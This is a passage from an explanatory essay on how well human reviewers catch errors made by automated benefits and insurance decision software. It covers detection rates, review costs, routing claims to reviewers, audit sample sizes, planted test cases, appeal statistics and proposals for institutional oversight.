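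An experiment on lie detection found a loss of this kind. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people who saw predictions from a model that was 90 percent accurate were right only 76 percent of the time. Other participants, who saw predictions from a much weaker model, were right 57 percent of the time, not significantly more often than the model. People are poor at spotting lies, so a reviewer checking a marriage record should do better, but an agency still can't assume that its reviewers will improve on weak software.

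The formula also treats the detection rate as fixed, which it probably isn't. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition*, tested 801 untrained volunteers on pairs of photographs. Each saw three correct matches and nine pairs of different people that commercial software would have accepted as matches. The volunteers caught some of the errors, but fewer of those the software would have made even at a stricter security setting. They also did better with some companies' software than with others', although the four products had comparable accuracy.

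Something similar could happen in a benefits office. An agency that cuts its software's error rate from 20 percent to 2 percent will probably remove the obvious mistakes first. If the reviewer then catches only 30 percent of the remaining errors, she corrects six errors per 1,000 claims and still changes about 29 correct decisions to incorrect ones.

### When one error is worse than another

Suppose the software with the 2 percent error rate has produced 1,000 refusals. The reviewer reverses some of them, granting the money to ten people who were entitled to it and 29 who weren't. The review is worth doing if the agency considers a wrongful refusal at least three times as bad as a wrongful grant.

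If the 1,000 decisions are grants, the reviewer stops ten wrongful payments and turns away 29 people who were entitled to theirs. Her review adds more errors than it corrects, and the result is even worse if wrongful refusals matter more than wrongful payments. An agency with limited staff therefore has good reason to review refusals more heavily than grants, unless its reviewers very rarely reject a valid claim.

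To include these harms and the reviewer's time, an agency can ask whether

e × d × A > (1 − e) × f × B + C,

where A is the average harm of the errors she corrects, B is the average harm of the errors she introduces, and C is the cost of reviewing one file. All three need the same unit, usually money. This is awkward because losing $400 is much worse for someone who can't pay the rent than for a government department.

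### What the time costs

An agency that reviews 1,000 decisions a day at 15 minutes each needs 250 staff hours a day, or about 36 employees who each review for seven hours. If it has only 100 staff hours a day, it can review 400 decisions, and the backlog grows by 600 a day. After 20 working days, 12,000 claimants are waiting. The agency could review all 1,000 decisions in 100 hours by allowing six minutes for each, but its reviewers would probably catch fewer errors.

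Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, assumes that an hour of a reviewer's time costs $40, including benefits. At that rate, 250 hours of review a day cost $10,000. With the worse software in the table, review removes a net 76 errors, at about $130 each, which is cheap if a typical error costs a widow several months of her pension. With the better software, the same review adds a net 19 errors.

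### Sending the right files to a person

Most programs have a mixture of easy and difficult claims. Suppose the software gets 1 percent wrong among 900 simple claims and 20 percent wrong among 100 difficult ones. The same illustrative reviewer then produces these results:

| Files she reviews | Staff hours | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 29 |
| All 1,000 | 250 | about 44 |
| Only the 100 difficult ones | 25 | about 21 |

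Reviewing a tenth of the files costs a tenth as much as reviewing all of them and leaves fewer than half as many errors. So the choice of files can matter more than the amount of review.

*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) describes a way to choose which claims people review. The software estimates the probability that each claim is valid. It refuses claims below a lower threshold, grants those above an upper one, and sends the rest to a person. The agency decides how many claims its staff can handle, then looks for the thresholds that produce the most correct decisions within that limit. An agency that doesn't let software refuse anyone can set the lower threshold at zero.

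If the probabilities are accurate and all errors count equally, staff should start with claims near 50 percent, where the software is most likely to be wrong. Muric and Minton's simulations show diminishing returns as people review more claims.

But their model assumes that the reviewer is always right, so extra review can waste money but can't add errors. A less reliable reviewer should stop earlier. If the software puts a claim at 95 percent, its decision has a 5 percent chance of being wrong. The illustrative reviewer breaks even at 5.7 percent, so on average her review would make that decision worse.

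Chohlas-Wood simulated this kind of routing with records from the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income American households buy food. From October 2027, states with payment error rates of at least 6 percent will have to pay part of the cost of benefits. Many states already use predictive models to choose cases for review.

The simulation compares these risk scores with a language model that would flag specific discrepancies, such as wages that don't match a pay stub. It assumes that checking one part of a file takes ten minutes and corrects the errors there half the time. Checking a flag takes five minutes and corrects a real error 80 percent of the time. In a combined approach, reviewers check the flags in the riskiest cases first and later search cases without flags.

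Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above 6 percent, the combined approach brought 26 below the threshold. Risk scores alone brought 25 below it, and flags alone 19. Flags did worst because the model can't find income that an applicant never reported. Where both the combined approach and risk scores alone got below the threshold, risk scores alone typically cost about seven times as much.

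Much of that difference comes from the assumption that checking a flag is quicker and more successful. Chohlas-Wood acknowledges that nobody has shown a language model can find SNAP errors this reliably. The combined approach stayed cheaper in most jurisdictions under other assumptions about speed and accuracy. However, the simulated reviewers miss errors but never introduce them, so their false override rate is zero.

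The official error rate also creates a bad incentive. The US Department of Agriculture estimates it from states' checks on households that receive benefits, so it doesn't count eligible families whom reviewers wrongly turn away. A state could lower its error rate by demanding more documents from everyone, even if some families went without benefits because they couldn't find them. Chohlas-Wood therefore recommends also measuring delays, paperwork and access to the correct benefit.

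In one state, experienced caseworkers took less than five minutes to check only a household's income, compared with about 7.5 minutes for a broader check. Based on past data, the state projected that three simple rules for choosing cases to review would cut its payment error rate by about 25 percent.

Any routing rule can miss a mistake that nobody expects. The faulty rule in Rosa's case treats her marriage as proven, so the software would not send her claim to a person. To find errors like that, the agency also has to review some files at random.

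### How many files should an auditor open?

If 2 percent of files contain an error, each random file has a 98 percent chance of not containing it. The chance that none of n files contains it is 0.98 to the power of n, which drops below 5 percent at 149 files. An auditor who opens 149 random files therefore has about a 95 percent chance of seeing the error at least once. Rarer errors need larger samples:

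| Share of files with the error | Random files needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The size of the program hardly matters if it is much larger than the sample, so 149 files work about as well for 8 million claims as for 8,000. But if the auditor recognizes the error only half the time, she needs 299 files instead of 149.

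Measuring how common an error is requires reviewing more files than finding one example does. To estimate a rate of around 2 percent to within one percentage point, an agency needs to review about 750 files.

A random sample can also miss a small group. If 1 percent of survivors married abroad, there is a 22 percent chance that 149 files will include none of them. A rule that fails for all of them could then pass the audit. The agency should take a separate sample of claims with foreign marriages, and do the same for other groups whose papers are unusual.

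An auditor can find a defect that affects every file by opening just one, if the checklist asks about that defect. VA's quality reviewers had no such question on their checklist when they passed letters without the required findings.

How the auditor checks each file also matters. For SNAP's quality control, states draw a random sample of households every month. Auditors re-examine each file, interview the household again and collect new information. They can discover a job the applicant never mentioned, which an auditor who only rereads the file would miss. This takes much longer than 15 minutes, but a state needs to do it only for a sample.

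### Planting errors

To measure a reviewer's detection rate, an agency needs to know which decisions were wrong when they reached her. One solution is to plant errors among her normal work. Airports do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, to see whether security staff notice.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software development, recommends regularly measuring how many planted faults a reviewer catches without the machine's help, and comparing her override rate with the machine's measured error rate. It concludes that a reviewer who never overrides a machine that makes mistakes isn't really reviewing.

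That conclusion requires a large enough number of files. If the software is wrong 2 percent of the time, a batch of 50 files has a 36 percent chance of containing no errors, so even a careful reviewer might have nothing to override. For a batch of 149 files, that chance falls to about 5 percent.

Tests of individual reviewers are also imprecise. A reviewer who catches 10 of 20 planted errors could plausibly have a true detection rate anywhere from 27 to 73 percent. An agency would do better to combine results from across an office before it changes the process, and it shouldn't discipline someone over a few missed errors.

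The planted errors should resemble the ones the software makes. Catching a misspelled name doesn't show that a reviewer would notice a missing breathing test on page 412. The agency should also plant correct decisions that look suspicious, since a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect detection rate. It has to keep the test files out of the payment system.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) has used planted cases to test the federal marketplace for subsidized health insurance. GAO's *Patient Protection And Affordable Care Act* (2025) reports that the marketplace approved all four fictitious applicants GAO submitted for 2024. GAO submitted 20 more for 2025. The Washington Times reports that the marketplace initially approved 19 of them and later canceled one for missing documents. Axios' *Obamacare exchanges vulnerable to fraud* (2025) reports that the other 18 still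 had coverage in September 2025, at a cost of more than $10,000 a month in subsidies.

These results are alarming, but GAO warns that they can't be generalized to everyone with this insurance. They also don't give a detection rate for the marketplace's staff, because GAO was testing the whole process, and they cover only wrongful grants. A pension agency could run the opposite test by submitting a claim for an invented widow who qualifies but has a foreign marriage certificate, then seeing whether it refuses her or makes her wait six months.

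### Hiding which cases the software flagged

Reviewers may search harder when they know that software has flagged a case. The extra searching turns up more errors in flagged cases, which makes the software look better than it is.

To keep investigators from searching flagged files harder than others, an agency can mix flagged files with randomly chosen ones without telling investigators which are which. Suppose they find errors in 30 of 100 flagged claims and 10 of 100 random ones. If they didn't know which claims were flagged, the agency can conclude that flagged claims are about three times as likely to contain an error. Otherwise, some of the difference may come from the investigators' extra effort.

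Reviewers can also use the random files to find errors the software misses. If 10 percent of random claims contain errors and the software flags very few of those errors, the agency needs to improve the model or stop relying on it to choose cases.

Blind mixing burdens claimants if the review requires them to provide documents. Someone with a valid claim may have to spend a weekend looking for old bank statements so that the agency can test its model. The agency can avoid most of this by first checking the information it already holds and contacting people only if it finds a problem.

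### Checking the decisions nobody changed

VA's inspectors audited overrides of its disability software but not the results that employees accepted. The example of the hypothetical reviewer shows why an agency needs to check both.

When the software is wrong 2 percent of the time, she overrides about 39 decisions in 1,000. Ten of these overrides are right and 29 are wrong, so an auditor who checks only the overrides will conclude that she interferes too much. She also accepts 961 decisions, ten of which are wrong. The auditor has to sample the accepted decisions too to learn that she misses half of the software's errors.

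Reviewers who wrongly override the software may need clearer guidance on the law, while those who accept bad results may need more time or better access to the original documents. The auditor should decide each sampled claim from those documents before she sees the software's result or the reviewer's decision, so that neither influences her.

*Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025) recommends that senior staff investigate if people suddenly override the software less often. The software may have improved, or people may be reluctant to disagree with it because of a new productivity target.

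### Can the agency reconstruct an old decision?

Another useful test is to ask staff to explain a payment from two years ago. They should be able to find the documents the software used, the version of the rules or model, the software's result, what the reviewer saw, and any change she made. If they can't, a claimant who appeals will struggle to find out what went wrong, and the agency may not know who else the same mistake affected.

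The Washington Times reports that in one 2024 case involving a fake application from GAO, the government approved the applicant's estimated income on the basis of documents GAO had never submitted. A good record would show which document the system had relied on, or that there wasn't one.

Agencies can't assume that their software keeps such a record. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of tools for monitoring and documenting AI systems and found that the tools rarely link what a system did at a particular moment to the data and model behind it and the people responsible. Many of the studies proposed a design or prototype, but fewer tested one in realistic conditions. An agency should therefore try to trace a few decisions before it buys a system, while it can still insist on better records.

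### Why successful appeals are a poor measure

Critics of health insurers often cite the share of appeals that patients win. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* reports that these private Medicare plans denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 percent of the denials that were appealed.

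Insurers reversed 80.7 percent of appealed denials, roughly 380,000 out of about 470,000, but those reversals made up only about 9 percent of all denials. Based on the appeal figures alone, the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from about 9 percent, if every unappealed denial was correct, to about 98 percent, if every unappealed denial was wrong.

As in the nH Predict dispute, people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, but some are too ill to appeal or don't know they can. A reversal may also depend on new evidence, so the first reviewer's decision could have been reasonable given what she had.

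Newer figures have the same weakness. Becker's (2026), in *Where prior authorization stands*, summarizes KFF's analysis of 2025 data:

| Type of plan | Requests denied | Appealed denials reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care | 14% | 47% |
| Affordable Care Act marketplace | 18% | 43% |

The lower reversal rate for marketplace plans doesn't show that their denials are more accurate, because their patients might appeal more of the weak cases or the plans might be less willing to admit mistakes. The fall from 80.7 to 67 percent in Medicare Advantage doesn't show an improvement either, because the figures come from separate sets of reports.

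An insurer that wants to know how often it wrongly refuses care should reopen a random sample of denials that nobody appealed. If independent doctors found that 30 of 300 such denials in Medicare Advantage were wrong, the best estimate would be about 360,000 wrong, unappealed denials a year. The insurer could then look for patterns in the errors and contact the patients.

Appeals are still useful for finding particular faults. If ten people win on the same point, the agency should check every other case where it applied the same rule.

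### Making the institution responsible

Green draws a more radical conclusion from the weakness of human review. He argues that governments should stop treating a reviewer as the main protection against bad software and make agencies justify using the software at all.

Under Green's proposal, an agency would first have to publish a written case for the software, explaining why the decision suits an algorithm and providing evidence that people can oversee it as planned. He suggests running quick experiments with ordinary volunteers, then testing the staff who will do the work. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan before the agency could use the software, and the agency would monitor how staff used it afterwards.

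Green would base the software's role on how much discretion a decision needs and whether the software is trustworthy. A trustworthy system would make most decisions that need little discretion, with people mainly supervising. If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the software isn't trustworthy, people should decide alone. In other cases, people should still make most or all of the decisions, and the software should play a part only as far as rigorous research shows that it helps.

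He also wants some uses banned, however accurate the software is. Even a reviewer who corrects every individual mistake can't make an unjust program fair.

Under this approach, before using its blood pressure summary tool on veterans' benefits claims, VA would have had to check whether employees noticed when readings were missing. Senior officials who had never tested whether anyone could catch an error would also find it harder to blame a junior employee for missing it.

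Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban make related recommendations for public benefits in a report by the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub. If software regularly gives people with cerebral palsy too little home care, for example, they want someone with more authority than caseworkers to correct the system, rather than leaving caseworkers to correct each award. They also want people who receive benefits to have a formal, paid role in overseeing the system, with the power to obtain information from the agency.

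Their recommendations draw on a workshop and existing research, and they acknowledge that research doesn't yet show which kinds of oversight work best in benefits administration. They also warn that oversight will probably offset some of the savings agencies expect from AI.

GAO has published a framework for federal agencies that covers an AI system from design to continuous monitoring after release. Harris (2025), in *Veterans Affairs*, recommended it to VA in testimony to Congress. VA had reported 229 uses of AI in 2024, up from 40 the year before, but still hadn't acted on GAO's advice to complete its public inventory of these uses. An agency without a full list can't be sure that it is monitoring every system.

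### Would this take too long?

Institutional oversight can delay useful software. Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to run experiments, write a report and wait for approval while its staff kept deciding claims by hand. Keeping the manual process in the meantime is risky too, because VA's staff often made mistakes when they reduced benefits manually. A fair evaluation would compare the new system with current practice, including the harm to people who wait.

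VA officials told GAO that existing policies on security, privacy and purchasing could hinder the use of generative AI, and that waits for security authorization had delayed purchases. Harris notes that VA's 2026 budget request included 931 fewer full-time IT positions. Extra testing would be difficult if those cuts included the staff who could do it.

Requiring public approval for every change could keep a known mistake in place. Late software updates had led VA to underpay burial benefits, and a long consultation on each correction would lengthen such delays. A sensible rule would require full approval for a new system or a major expansion, but let staff correct errors immediately and publish what they changed.

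Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban suggest another way to protect claimants from delay. If an agency can't provide timely oversight, it should consider presuming that people qualify. This would help someone who can't pay the rent, and it would give managers a reason to hire enough reviewers. But it could lead to many wrongful grants, particularly if fraudsters learned when the agency was short of staff. The agency could limit the cost by making the payments temporary, and it could promise not to reclaim them from people who had applied honestly.

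Smaller organizations would struggle with much of this. A pension fund with 2,000 members can't run a large experiment or employ its own auditors. Funds that use the same administrator could share the cost of testing its software, though each would still need to check the rules specific to its plan.

A more basic objection is that the institution may ignore what it learns, as VA's Pension and Fiduciary Service did when it closed an analyst's report of a defect in its automated decisions. More reports and committees wouldn't have helped if that service had controlled them too. The unit that writes the rules shouldn't choose the audit sample or be able to close complaints about its own work.
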